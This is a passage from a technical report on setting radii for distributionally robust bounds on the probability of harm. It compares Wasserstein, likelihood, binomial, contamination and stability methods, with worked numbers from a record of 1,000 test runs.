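For $N = 1{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.05$, this is 0.0429. Recorded margins run from 0 to 2, so the area is at most 2 × 0.0429, which gives a radius of 0.086. The total movement allowed across the 1,000 runs is therefore 86. The nearest-first procedure in Chen and colleagues' work on Wasserstein balls uses 44 of this to move the 48 runs at 0.5 and 1.0 into harm, and the remaining 42 to move 21 of the runs at 2.0. With the two runs that were already harmful, that makes 71 harmful runs, so the upper probability of harm is 0.071.

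This guarantee holds for any sample size, any number of conditions, and every loss that depends only on the margin. For example, the expected graded loss (2 minus the margin) is at most 0.056 + 0.086 = 0.142. But a decision that changes the unsafe set also changes the margins, so each such decision has its own distribution of margins, which the tester must cover separately.

For bounding the probability of harm alone, a Wasserstein set gives a much looser bound than applying the DKW inequality directly. The DKW inequality bounds the error of the cumulative distribution function at a margin of 0, so the true probability of harm is at most 0.002 + 0.043 = 0.045. The Wasserstein set is larger because it limits only the total area between the curves, and in the worst case all of that area goes toward increasing the probability of harm.

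The same reduction works for linear prediction models, whose loss depends on the data only through one weighted sum. Kuhn and colleagues describe finite-sample results for these models with a radius of order $N^{-1/2}$. If the loss depends on $k > 2$ such sums, the radius is of order $N^{-1/k}$.

### Bounding the loss without covering the distribution

What if the loss depends on all the conditions? Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, keeps a radius of order $N^{-1/2}$ by giving up coverage and asking only that the worst-case loss exceed the true loss. The main assumption is that the true distribution satisfies a transport inequality,

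$$W(Q,P^*) \le \sqrt{\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P^*)} \quad \text{for every } Q.$$

Under this condition, a distribution far from the truth in Wasserstein distance must also have a large KL divergence from it, and large KL divergences are what make a sample improbable. If no two outcomes are more than $D$ apart, the inequality holds with $\tau = D^2/2$. (Gao quotes the larger, safe value $2D^2$.) For a single loss $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$, it follows with probability at least $1-\eta$ that

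$$E_{P^*}[f] \le E_P[f] + L\sqrt{\frac{\tau\log(1/\eta)}{N}}.$$

The square root serves as the radius and does not include the number of conditions. With $D = 2$, it is 0.077 for the test record, compared with 1.13 for covering a distribution over five conditions. The bound on the expected graded loss is then 0.133. For a single bounded loss, this is Hoeffding's inequality, which needs no ambiguity set.

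Gao's contribution is larger when there are many decisions. The radius then also depends on the number of small balls needed to cover the set of decisions, and the bound has a remainder of order $1/N$. For a decision with $k$ adjustable parameters, the radius is of order $\sqrt{k/N}$, up to a logarithm, and a finer argument sometimes removes $k$ as well. For order-1 Wasserstein sets, the theorem requires Lipschitz losses. Replacing the Lipschitz term with the worst-case loss itself also requires that the range of possible conditions be unbounded and that each loss reach its steepest slope far from the data. For order 2, the losses must be smooth and the transport inequality must hold in a stronger form. All these guarantees hold for finite samples.

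The harm indicator jumps from 0 to 1, so the versions that a tester could compute do not apply to it. The tester can still bound harm by using a ramp that lies above the indicator, but must fix the ramp before seeing the record. A ramp that falls from 1 at the unsafe set to 0 at a margin of 2.0 has mean 0.028 and Lipschitz constant 1/2. The harm bound is then 0.028 + 0.039 = 0.067, hardly better than the 0.071 from the margins.

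Jose Blanchet and co-authors instead set the radius using the Wasserstein profile function. For a candidate value of some quantity, the function gives the shortest Wasserstein distance from the record to any distribution with that value. For example, lowering the mean margin by 0.01 requires moving probability an average distance of 0.01, so the profile function at a mean 0.01 lower is 0.01. By the central limit theorem, the true mean is at most 1.645 standard errors below the observed mean with about 95% probability. In the test record, 1.645 standard errors is 0.013, so a radius of 0.013 is enough to bound the mean margin, while covering the whole distribution of margins took a radius of 0.086.

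Blanchet and co-authors apply this to optimal decisions. According to Gao, they look for the smallest radius at which the set contains at least one distribution that shares an optimal decision with the true distribution. This radius is of order $N^{-1/2}$ for a fixed number of conditions. The result is a confidence region for the best decision and holds only as $N$ grows without limit, so it cannot replace a bound on harm computed from 1,000 runs.

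More recent work has relaxed some of these conditions. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick proved finite-sample bounds for smooth losses in 2023. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) report in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that those bounds avoid the curse of dimensionality and, unlike most earlier ones, allow a radius that does not shrink to 0. They also bound excess loss, which is how much worse the chosen decision does than the best one available in the environment where people use it. For Lipschitz losses and under boundedness conditions, their statistical error is of order $N^{-1/2}$ at any sample size. However, a system with low excess loss can still cause harm often, because excess loss only compares its decision with the best one available.

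Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, allows losses that jump. The method takes the largest increase in loss that moving any recorded run by a distance $t$ could cause, and draws the lowest concave curve above it. The height of the curve at the radius bounds the gap between the worst-case loss and the nominal one. In the test record the nearest safe run has a margin of 0.5, so for harm the curve rises from 0 to 1 over that distance. At the radius of 0.086 the certificate is 0.002 + 0.086/0.5 = 0.174, while the exact worst case is 0.071. The radius must still cover the sampling error for the certificate to apply to the true distribution, and Chu uses a radius of order $N^{-1/d}$, which again shrinks slowly with $N$ when the dimension $d$ is high.

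### Calibrating a likelihood set

The coverage theorem is of little use for KL sets and other φ-divergence sets around a raw record, because these sets exclude the true distribution whenever it is continuous. But Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, shows that likelihood sets, which Lam calls Burg-entropy balls, can still give bounds as accurate as those from the central limit theorem, even when their probability of containing the true distribution is low or even zero.

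The explanation comes from empirical likelihood, a theory that Art Owen developed from 1988 onwards. Let $p$ be the observed harm rate. Among all distributions with harm probability $q$, the smallest divergence from the record is

$$\pi(q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The upper probability over the likelihood set is the largest $q$ with $\pi(q) \le r$. The bound is therefore valid if $\pi(q^*) \le r$ at the true harm probability $q^*$, even when the full distribution of margins lies outside the set. For $q$ close to $p$, a Taylor expansion gives

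$$2N\pi(q) \approx \frac{N(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}.$$

When $q = q^*$, the right side is the observed rate's error, measured in standard errors and squared. The distribution of this quantity approaches the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom as $N$ grows, so the radius should be a quantile of that chi-square distribution divided by $2N$.

The 95% quantile, 3.84, gives an interval that misses the true probability of harm 5% of the time, counting misses at both ends. An assessor who worries only about underestimating harm can use the 90% quantile, 2.71, because about half of the misses overestimate harm. The radius is then 2.71/2,000 = 0.00135, and the upper probability of harm is 0.0053, compared with 0.0062 for the 95% quantile.

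The factor of 2 is easy to omit. Kuhn and colleagues give the radius as the quantile divided by $N$, which is twice the necessary radius under their definition of the likelihood divergence, which this report also uses. This error is conservative. It raises the bound from 0.0053 to 0.0073 and turns a 95% bound into one of about 99%. Using half the necessary radius would be dangerous, because the bound would then have less than the stated confidence. For a general φ-divergence, the radius is $\varphi''(1)$ times the quantile, divided by $2N$. The factor $\varphi''(1)$ is 1 for both orders of KL and 2 for the Pearson and Neyman divergences as defined earlier, so the quantile divided by $N$ is correct for those two.

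With these radii, all four divergences converge to the same bound as the number of runs grows, but their bounds still differ substantially for two harms in 1,000 runs. The Pearson set gives 0.0043, the usual KL set 0.0047, the likelihood set 0.0053 and the Neyman set 0.0060. The Pearson bound is the textbook normal approximation, and the Neyman bound is Wilson's score bound, a standard correction of it.

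The guarantee is asymptotic, so for rare harms the actual chance of error can be noticeably higher than the stated 5%. If the true harm probability is just above 0.0053, a record of 1,000 runs has two harms or fewer about 10% of the time, and the likelihood bound is then too low. The chance of error can be even higher near the calibrated bound for a record with no harms, which is 0.00135. A system with a harm probability of 0.0014 produces such a record 25% of the time.

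One degree of freedom is right for a single event or a single loss. To bound every loss on the four recorded margins at once, the set must contain the whole distribution over them, which requires three degrees of freedom. The 95% quantile is then 7.81, the radius is 0.0039, and the harm bound rises to 0.0089. For a continuous range of decisions, Lam uses a chi-square process, which has one chi-square variable for each decision, and derives the radius from the probability that the process exceeds a given level for at least one decision.

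### The least conservative bound at a given error rate

Chi-square calibration takes the likelihood set as given. Van Parys and colleagues ask whether another rule for turning data into a bound would do better. They consider rules that assign a bound $\hat{c}(P)$ to each possible record $P$, vary continuously with $P$, and do not otherwise depend on $N$. They require the probability that the true expected loss exceeds the bound to fall at least as fast as $e^{-rN}$, whatever the true distribution. Of the rules that meet this requirement, the upper expectation over the likelihood set of radius $r$ is the only one that gives the lowest bounds.

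The reason is Sanov's theorem, by which, with finitely many possible outcomes, a true distribution $Q$ produces records close to $P'$ with probability about $e^{-N\,\mathrm{KL}(P'\|Q)}$. Suppose a rule's bound for some record $P'$ is below $E_Q[f]$ for a $Q$ with $\mathrm{KL}(P'\|Q) < r$. If $Q$ were the truth, the probability of records close to $P'$ would fall more slowly than $e^{-rN}$, and by continuity the rule would disappoint on all of them. An acceptable rule must therefore give at least $E_Q[f]$ for every such $Q$, and so at least the upper expectation over the likelihood set. This upper expectation is itself acceptable, because it disappoints only if $\mathrm{KL}(P\|P^*) > r$, and the probability of that falls at rate $r$.

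The usual KL set does not meet the requirement at the same radius. Its bound for the test record is lower than the likelihood set's, so under some true distributions the expected harm exceeds the bound more often than the rate allows.

In this theorem $r$ is the decay rate, with no factor of 2, and Van Parys and colleagues stress that their set is not meant as a confidence region. For an error of 5% from 1,000 runs, $e^{-rN} = 0.05$ gives $r = \log(20)/N = 0.0030$, the radius that gave the earlier upper probability of 0.0077. The theorem concerns large $N$, but for a single event Chernoff's inequality makes the bound $e^{-rN}$ valid at every sample size. The bound is cautious, because if the true harm probability were 0.0077, two or fewer harms would occur only about 1.7% of the time, less than the 5% allowed.

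The optimal rule gives a higher bound than chi-square calibration, or than the exact 0.0063 derived next, because the theorem compares only exponential rates of decay. It ignores factors that change more slowly, which still matter at an error of 5%. The two radii for the likelihood set differ by a factor of about 2.2 at that error, but only about 1.2 at an error of one in a million. The rule also keeps $r$ fixed as data accumulate. Kuhn and colleagues point out that the bound then never converges to the true value, and that later work by Bennouna and Van Parys restores convergence by letting the error fall more slowly.

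### The binomial bound

All of this machinery has a much older competitor. The number of harmful runs in a record of independent runs has a binomial distribution, and the exact 95% upper bound is the harm probability $q$ at which two harms or fewer would occur exactly 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{1000}{k}q^k(1-q)^{1000-k} = 0.05.$$

The solution is $q = 0.0063$. If the true probability is higher, fewer than 5% of records will have this few harms, so the guarantee holds at any sample size. The table compares the 95% bounds for the test record.

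| Method | Radius | Upper probability of harm | Valid for | Sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood set, one degree of freedom | 0.00135 | 0.0053 | this event | large |
| Exact binomial | none | 0.0063 | this event | any |
| Likelihood set, radius log(20)/N | 0.0030 | 0.0077 | this event | any |
| Likelihood set, three degrees of freedom | 0.0039 | 0.0089 | every loss on the four margins | large |
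| DKW inequality | none | 0.045 | every threshold on the margin | any |
| Wasserstein set on margins | 0.086 | 0.071 | every loss that depends on the margin | any |
| Wasserstein set on five conditions | 1.13 | 0.59 | every loss | any |

The only bound below the exact one is 0.0053, and it is lower because it fails more often than its confidence level allows. The binomial bound is enough for a single event fixed in advance, provided conditions are the same in testing and use. An assessor who receives a Wasserstein bound of 0.071 in this case should ask for the binomial one.

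The Wasserstein bound is more than ten times as large as the binomial bound because its radius covers the whole distribution of margins, not just the harm probability. The DKW inequality allows an error of 0.043 at every margin. That suits events that happen about half the time, but the standard error of the observed harm rate is only 0.0014. On this record, a Wasserstein radius of 0.0021, a fortieth of the one that covers the distribution of margins, would reproduce the binomial bound.

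The binomial bound also fits the coverage theorem. The set of all distributions with a harm probability of at most 0.0063 is convex, and a set built this way contains the true distribution at least 95% of the time. It restricts only the probability of harm, so it does not constrain near misses or the cost of damage.

A developer can easily break the condition that the event be fixed in advance. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a system in 1,000 separate runs each, and every version has a true harm probability of 0.005. The probability that at least one version shows no more than one harm is 56%. The binomial bound for one harm is 0.0047, which is below the true probability, so a developer who releases the version with the fewest harms and reports its bound is wrong more than half the time. Dividing the permitted error probability by 20 fixes this. Each bound then has a permitted error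 probability of 0.25%, all 20 bounds hold together with probability of at least 95%, and the bound for a version with one harm is 0.0082. When the decisions form a continuum, there is no finite number to divide by, so the developer needs one of the methods that hold for all decisions at once.

### Cross-validation and the bootstrap

Gao notes that in practice people often choose the radius by cross-validation. They split the record into parts, leave one part out, optimize the decision on the rest at several candidate radii, and measure the average loss on the part left out. They repeat this for each part and keep the radius with the lowest average loss.

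Cross-validation is a reasonable way to find a decision that performs well, but it doesn't make the worst-case loss an upper bound on the true loss. It never checks whether the worst-case loss exceeded the loss on the held-out data. It may even select a radius of 0, which makes the worst-case loss equal to the observed loss, and the observed loss is below the true loss about half the time. Cross-validation cannot choose a radius for a system that is already built, because there is no decision left to optimize and the harm rate on the held-out data is the same for every candidate radius.

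A tester could instead pick the smallest radius whose worst-case loss exceeds the loss on the left-out part in 95% of the splits, which is closer to what a guarantee needs. But the splits reuse the same 1,000 runs and are not independent trials, so the 95% describes only how often the bound held within this one record. Because the record contains only two harms, the result also depends heavily on which parts they fall in.

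The bootstrap has a similar limitation. It estimates sampling error from the variation among many new records, each made by drawing 1,000 runs with replacement from the original record. For the test record, the number of harms in a resample has a 95% quantile of 5, which suggests an upper probability of 0.005. If the true probability of harm were just above that, two harms or fewer would occur about 12% of the time. If the original record contains no harms, neither do the resamples, so the estimated sampling error and the bound are both 0, however many resamples are drawn.

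The simplest way to get both a well-tuned decision and a guarantee is to use separate runs. The tester chooses the radius and the decision on one part of the data, by any method, and then computes the binomial bound on the remaining runs. The bound needs no correction because the decision is fixed before those runs are used. However, it is looser because it uses fewer runs. If 500 runs remain and one of them is harmful, the bound is 0.0095 instead of 0.0063.

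## Setting the radius to cover conditions the tests did not include

A radius that covers sampling error protects against an unlucky test record but not against distribution shift, a difference between the distribution under test and the one in deployment. More testing shrinks this radius towards zero but does not reduce the shift. A bound for deployment therefore needs a second radius, based on evidence from outside the test record. Below, $P^*$ is the distribution that produced the test runs, $P$ is the record and $Q$ is the distribution in deployment.

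### Why test data cannot reveal the shift

Suppose a developer will sell a system to one of two customers. The first will use it exactly as the testers did, and the second will bring tasks on which it causes harm 10% of the time. The 1,000 test runs have the same distribution either way, so the developer cannot use them to calculate which customer to expect. Chen and colleagues likewise note in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* that the training data do not identify the contamination fraction. Li and colleagues find no principled way to choose a Wasserstein radius from training data alone.

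Logs from deployment are of limited help because they often record the conditions of each run but not whether it caused harm. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) considers a developer who knows the full test distribution and how often each condition occurs in deployment. Even this developer cannot determine the accuracy in deployment without a further assumption that fixes how outcomes depend on conditions there.

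The test record shows how much the assumption matters. As before, suppose that 100 of the 1,000 runs were long tasks and that both harmful runs were among them. Logs now show that 30% of tasks in deployment are long. If long tasks are as risky as they were in testing, the harm probability is 0.006, as calculated earlier. This assumption is called covariate shift. Label shift is the opposite assumption, that harmful runs and safe runs each keep their old mix of tasks. All harmful runs are then long, as are 98 of every 998 safe ones, and the harm probability $h$ must satisfy

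$$h + (1-h)\frac{98}{998} = 0.3,$$

which gives $h = 0.22$. Both answers fit the test record and the logs perfectly, and one is 37 times the other. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data* proves that no single method can be right in both cases. Someone has to know why the share of long tasks rose.

### Where a radius can come from

The most direct evidence for setting the radius is the size of past shifts. A developer who has records from several sites or periods can compute the distance between them. If the next site is no more likely than any earlier one to show the largest shift, its shift exceeds the largest of $k$ past shifts with probability at most $1/(k+1)$. Nineteen past shifts are therefore enough for 95% confidence, but few developers have that many, and the assumption fails when the next site has a new kind of customer.

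Measured distances also contain sampling error. If two testers each drew 1,000 runs from the test record's distribution, their margins would differ by a Wasserstein distance of about 0.010 on average, so a measured shift of that size may be due to chance alone.

Past shifts can vary widely even within one subject. *MASH-Bench* (2026) compares four databases of mass shootings. The two most similar are 1.66 apart in Wasserstein distance and 0.26 in total variation, while another database, GVA, is at a Wasserstein distance of 7.77 to 9.41 from the other three. A radius based on the closest pair would have been far too small to cover GVA. *MASH-Bench* also found that distance alone did not explain why classifiers failed to transfer to or from GVA, which lacked some of the features the other databases recorded.

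For gradual change, the analyst can bound the drift per period. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2025) builds Wasserstein sets for data whose distribution changes over time, assuming the distribution moves by at most $\rho$ from one period to the next. By the triangle inequality, a record that is ten periods old needs a radius of at most $10\rho$. If the mean instead follows a random walk, its expected displacement over $T$ periods grows only as $\sqrt{T}$. A radius based on that expectation would be smaller, but the actual displacement could exceed it.

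Several recent methods learn the radius from past data. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) adjusts a multiplier on the radius towards a target of 0.90 using only past observations, and describes its radius on real data as an empirical tuning rule. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) tested how often learned sets contained a numerical stand-in for the true distribution, with a target of 95%. One method, conditional conformal calibration, achieved 94.7% for conditions between those in the training data. Its coverage fell to 91.0% and 76.2% in two regions outside them, and to 19.4% when the predictive model was wrong, and these are the cases where a safety assessor most needs the radius to be reliable.

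Updating the radius during use works better when outcomes arrive quickly. In a sequence of 1,500 observations with an abrupt change, an adaptive rule from the same work achieved 94.9% coverage overall and took 123 observations to recover after the change. A rule that gave recent data more weight took 292. A system that can cause serious harm may cause it before the rule recovers.

Engineering limits can justify a radius without historical data. If deployment differs from testing only through a sensor whose error moves a run by at most 0.01, the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.01, though the infinite-order set suits this case better. A contract might limit unfamiliar tasks to 0.5% of use, which would justify a contamination fraction of 0.005, provided the other 99.5% of use resembles the tests.

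When neither history nor engineering determines the radius, an organization can declare one as a budget for shift, as Chen and colleagues do with the contamination fraction. A declared radius is useful for comparing systems on equal terms, but harm is guaranteed to stay below the stated level only if the shift stays within that radius. Declaring a larger radius also has a drawback. Li and colleagues bound the excess loss of a DRO decision by a sum in which one term falls as the radius grows, until the set includes the deployment distribution, while another term, the loss due to caution, keeps rising.

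### The smallest shift that breaks a tolerance

An assessor who cannot defend a radius can instead set the highest acceptable probability of harm and find the smallest distribution shift that could push the probability above that limit. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, call this smallest shift the stability of a system. They argue that people find it easier to say how much deterioration they can accept than how large a shift is plausible.

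For the test record, each entry below is the size of shift at which the upper probability of harm reaches the tolerance.

| Measure of shift | 1% tolerance | 5% tolerance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.004 | 0.044 |
| KL divergence, usual order | 0.0081 | 0.114 |
| KL divergence, likelihood order | 0.0048 | 0.043 |
| Contamination fraction | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Total variation distance | 0.008 | 0.048 |
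| Cap on the density ratio | 5 | 25 |

The Wasserstein entries come from moving the nearest runs first, as before. The KL entries come from substituting $p = 0.002$ and $q = 0.01$ or $0.05$ into the divergence formula. For contamination, solving $(1-\varepsilon) \times 0.002 + \varepsilon = 0.01$ gives $\varepsilon = 0.00802$.

Each entry describes a concrete event, so engineers can ask whether some change in the environment could make all eight near misses fail, or whether 0.8% of use might involve something entirely untested. The radii cannot be compared across entries, so a KL divergence of 0.0081 cannot be called a larger shift than a Wasserstein distance of 0.004.

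Gupta and Rothenhäusler had earlier applied the same idea to statistical estimates in *The s-value* (2021). *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) gives their measure as $e^{-r}$, where $r$ is the smallest KL divergence at which an estimated parameter reaches 0 and so can change sign. A value near 1 means a tiny shift is enough to bring the parameter to 0. On the same scale, the test record's value is 0.992 for a 1% tolerance and 0.892 for a 5% one.

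*Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) allows two kinds of change at once, with separate penalties for reweighting cases and for altering them. One example finds the change with the smallest total penalty that raises a classifier's error rate from 1% to 30%. Setting either penalty to infinity leaves only the other kind of change, so an analyst can see whether the system is more vulnerable to a new mix of cases or to corrupted ones.

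The reverse calculation avoids choosing a radius, but someone still has to judge whether the shift that breaks the tolerance is plausible. Sampling error in the record also affects the result. Replacing the observed 0.002 with the 95% binomial bound of 0.0063 lowers the contamination fraction that breaks a 1% tolerance from 0.8% to about 0.4%, and the KL divergence from 0.0081 to 0.0009. Namkoong and colleagues prove that this kind of error is worse for large deteriorations, where even the best possible estimator converges more slowly.

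Li and colleagues study a related method called robust satisficing, which replaces the radius with a target loss. It looks for the decision whose loss exceeds the target by the smallest multiple of the shift. With a target of 1%, the test record gives

$$Q(H) \le 0.01 + 0.91\, W(Q,P) \quad \text{for every } Q.$$

The slope is the value of $\lambda$ in the Wasserstein dual formula at which the expectation term equals 0.01. In one comparison, DRO does better when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not, while satisficing can do better when the direction is known and the analyst has badly underestimated the size.

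### Combining sampling error and shift

Suppose the developer can defend a shift of $W(Q,P^*) \le 0.01$. The earlier worst case of 0.016 treated the record as exact. To allow for sampling error as well, the simplest method is to add the two radii. By the triangle inequality,

$$W(Q,P) \le W(Q,P^*) + W(P^*,P) \le 0.01 + 0.086 = 0.096,$$

with 95% confidence. Here both distances are between distributions of margins. (Moving a run by some distance changes its margin by at most that distance, so a limit on the shift in conditions also limits the shift in margins.) At a radius of 0.096, the nearest-first procedure moves 74 safe runs into harm. With the two runs that were already harmful, that makes 76, so the upper probability of harm is 0.076.

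Most of this bound pays for covering the whole distribution of margins, which is unnecessary. The dual formula holds just as well around $P^*$ as around the record. For any fixed $\lambda \ge 0$ and every $Q$ within $\theta$ of $P^*$,

$$Q(H) \le \lambda\theta + E_{P^*}\!\left[(1-\lambda\, d(Z,H))^+\right].$$

The only unknown on the right-hand side is the mean of a quantity between 0 and 1. The tester can observe that quantity in every run, so estimating its mean is a standard statistical problem.

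Fix $\lambda = 1$ before looking at the record and let $Y = (1 - d(Z,H))^+$. A harmful run has $Y = 1$, a near miss at 0.5 has $Y = 0.5$, and a run with a margin of 1.0 or more has $Y = 0$. The sample mean is 0.002 + 0.008 × 0.5 = 0.006, and the sample variance $V$ is 0.00397. The empirical Bernstein inequality says that, with probability at least $1-\eta$,

$$E_{P^*}[Y] \le \bar{Y} + \sqrt{\frac{2V\log(2/\eta)}{N}} + \frac{7\log(2/\eta)}{3(N-1)},$$

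where $\bar{Y}$ is the sample mean. With $N = 1{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.05$, the right side is

$$0.0060 + 0.0054 + 0.0086 = 0.0200.$$

Adding $\lambda\theta = 0.01$ gives an upper probability of harm of about 0.030, less than half of what adding the radii gave.

This bound is valid for any $\lambda$ fixed in advance. Every $\lambda$ gives an upper bound in the dual formula, and a suboptimal choice only loosens the bound. Fixing $\lambda$ in advance makes the values of $Y$ independent draws of a fixed function, as the Bernstein inequality requires. If the tester instead tried many values of $\lambda$ on the record and kept the one with the lowest bound, that bound could be low by chance. The tester can correct for a choice among ten values by dividing the permitted error by ten, which raises the bound for $\lambda = 1$ from 0.030 to 0.037.

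A pilot record or knowledge of typical near misses can suggest a value for $\lambda$ before testing, because $1/\lambda$ is the distance from harm within which a run counts as partly harmful. The choice matters little here, since $\lambda = 2$ would have given 0.034 and $\lambda = 0.5$ would have given 0.052.

The same calculation shows that, with 95% confidence, $Q(H) \le 0.020 + W(Q,P^*)$ for all $Q$ simultaneously, because the only random quantity is the mean of $Y$, which does not depend on the shift. The bound stays within a 5% tolerance for shifts up to 0.030, compared with 0.044 when the record is treated as exact.

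Nearly half of the 0.020 comes from the last term of the Bernstein inequality, which is poorly suited to such a small mean. Hoeffding's version of the Chernoff bound, which also holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, gives 0.014 for the mean and 0.024 for harm. The tester should also choose the inequality before seeing the record.

KL divergence has no triangle inequality, so the tester cannot simply add its radii. But the KL bound on harm depends on $P^*$ only through $P^*(H)$ and increases with it, so the tester can first take the binomial bound of 0.0063 and then solve the KL equation with $p = 0.0063$. At a radius of 0.01, this gives 0.020, compared with 0.011 for the record alone.

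### Contamination and total variation

A Wasserstein radius is hard to justify when nobody can say how far apart two conditions are, or when some part of deployment may be wholly unfamiliar. Huber's contamination set, in which a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases can be anything, needs no ground distance. For a general loss, its upper expectation is

$$(1-\varepsilon)E_P[f] + \varepsilon \sup f.$$

A total variation set contains every distribution that changes the probability of any event by at most $\varepsilon$. Its upper expectation, which Chen and colleagues quote from Kuhn and colleagues and prove in a new way, is

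$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\varepsilon}(f) + \varepsilon \sup f,$$

where the CVaR is the average over the worst fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of cases. The new proof splits the change into two steps. First, the worst case deletes a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the most harmless cases, which turns the mean into a CVaR. Then it replaces them with the worst possible outcome. Contamination allows only an unselective replacement, where the cases that disappear are a representative sample.

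For the test record with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the results are as follows.

| Change allowed | Upper probability of harm | Upper expectation of the graded loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting harmless cases | 0.00202 | 0.0566 |
| Contamination | 0.01198 | 0.0754 |
| Total variation | 0.01200 | 0.0760 |

For rare harms the last two are almost the same, but the total variation and contamination sets can differ greatly in which deployments they include. Suppose 0.5% of test runs used a feature that the developer later removed, and nothing else changed. The total variation distance is only 0.005. But every member of a contamination set assigns each event at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of its nominal probability, so no contamination set with $\varepsilon$ below 1 contains this deployment. An assessor who expects some test conditions to disappear should use total variation.

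Sampling error is easy to include for a single harm by using the binomial bound of 0.0063 as the nominal probability. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the worst-case probability of the harm is then 0.0162 under contamination and 0.0163 under total variation.

Neither set reflects near misses, so both complement a Wasserstein set, which does. If the distribution of 99% of deployment cases lies within a Wasserstein distance of 0.01 of the record and the other 1% could be anything, the upper probability of harm is 0.99 × 0.016 + 0.01 = 0.026, before sampling error. In imprecise probability, adding such an allowance to an existing credal set has long been called discounting, and it expresses the possibility that the source of information is unreliable.

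### Contamination when the loss has no limit

Contamination makes the upper expectation of an unbounded loss infinite. If 1% of cases can be anything, each of them could have a loss of a million, which adds 10,000 to the expected loss, or a billion, which adds ten million, and so on without limit. The bound is infinite for every decision, so it gives no way to tell a good decision from a bad one. The same happens with any ambiguity set that contains a contamination set, including total variation balls.

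Chen and colleagues solve this by restricting the contamination to a bulk set, a bounded region that contains most of the test distribution. They use one part of the record to learn the region's shape, usually an ellipsoid around the mean or a box, through a score that grows with distance from the centre. They use a separate part, with $m$ observations, to set its size. The DKW inequality gives a distance $r$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the observed share of scores below a threshold is within $r$ of the true share for every threshold. They pick the smallest threshold with an observed share of at least $1-\gamma+r$, so the bulk set contains at least $1-\gamma$ of the true test distribution with probability at least $1-\delta$.

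With $m = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $r$ is again 0.043, so $\gamma$ cannot be lower than that. For $\gamma = 0.05$, the threshold is the 993rd smallest score. Using $\gamma = 0.05$ requires at least about 740 observations, which the paper acknowledges is restrictive for small datasets.

Inside the bulk set $B$, the worst-case loss is finite:

$$(1-\varepsilon)E_{P_B}[f] + \varepsilon \sup_{z\in B} f(z),$$

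where $P_B$ is the nominal distribution restricted to $B$ and rescaled. For a linear loss and an ellipsoid, the supremum is the loss at the centre plus a multiple of a norm, so standard solvers can minimize the whole expression quickly.

Their certificate relates this expression to the true expected loss in deployment. Suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon^*$ of deployment is contaminated, and that the loss is non-negative and has a finite $p$-th moment in deployment for some $p > 1$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected loss is then at most

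$$(1-\varepsilon_{\text{eff}})E_{P_B}[f] + \varepsilon_{\text{eff}}\sup_{z\in B} f(z) + M_p\, g^{\,1-1/p}.$$

Here $M_p$ is the $p$-th root of that moment, and $g$ bounds the probability that a deployment case falls outside the bulk. The bound $g$ equals $(1-\varepsilon^*)\gamma$ plus the share of deployment cases that are both contaminated and outside the bulk. The effective fraction $\varepsilon_{\text{eff}}$ combines the contamination inside the bulk with any mismatch between the nominal distribution and the true test distribution.

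An assessor cannot compute this certificate from test data, because the contamination fraction, the location of the contamination, and the moment $M_p$ are all facts about deployment. Chen and colleagues describe the theorem as a structural decomposition when no deployment data are available. They offer a diagnostic for the mismatch of the nominal distribution, but it gives only a lower bound, so it can show that a model is bad but not that it is good. The method replaces an infinite bound with a finite one by assuming a limit on the average loss in extreme cases, which the test record cannot confirm.

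The bulk set does not help bound the probability of harm, because the harm indicator is already bounded and harm often lies in the extreme conditions that the bulk set leaves out. The certificate must then include all probability outside the bulk as possible harm, and with 1,000 observations that probability alone is at least 0.043 before any contamination.

The three experiments test how good the resulting decisions are. In the first, a shop must stock five products whose demand has heavy tails, with a cost of 3 per unsold unit and 8 per unit short. Demand spikes made up 0%, 10% or 20% of the test data. In both settings with spikes, the new method had the lowest average of mean cost and standard deviation. Without spikes, its decisions were too cautious at large $\varepsilon$, though its best result was similar to those of the best competitors. It took 1.3 seconds in total, compared with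 1.7 to 3.6 for three KL methods and 23.5 for a Wasserstein method designed for outliers.

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues predicted house prices in western California from data in the east of the state. They left out a band between the two regions containing 30% of the data and tuned $\varepsilon$ by cross-validation within the east.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Average of the worst 2% of errors |
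| --- | --- | --- |
| Bulk-calibrated contamination | $107,000 | $239,000 |
| Wasserstein | $123,000 | $265,000 |
| Ordinary training | $127,000 | $277,000 |
| CVaR | $130,000 | $272,000 |

In the third, a linear classifier labeled online comments as toxic or not. The main measure was its lowest accuracy across 16 groups, defined by the identity mentioned and the correct label. The new method added contamination to group DRO, which takes the worst case over mixtures of the groups.

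| Method | Mean accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group DRO with contamination | 0.828 | 0.516 |
| Group DRO | 0.770 | 0.456 |
| χ² divergence set | 0.798 | 0.247 |
| CVaR | 0.835 | 0.230 |
| Ordinary training | 0.891 | 0.022 |

Running group DRO on the same filtered data, without the contamination term, gave a worst-group accuracy of only 0.453, so the filtering doesn't explain the gain. Still, 0.516 is barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing between two answers. These are good results for choosing decisions under shift, but they aren't evidence that any particular $\varepsilon$ covers the next deployment, because the last two experiments used validation data to guide the choice and the first tried a range of values.

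### Shift in control systems

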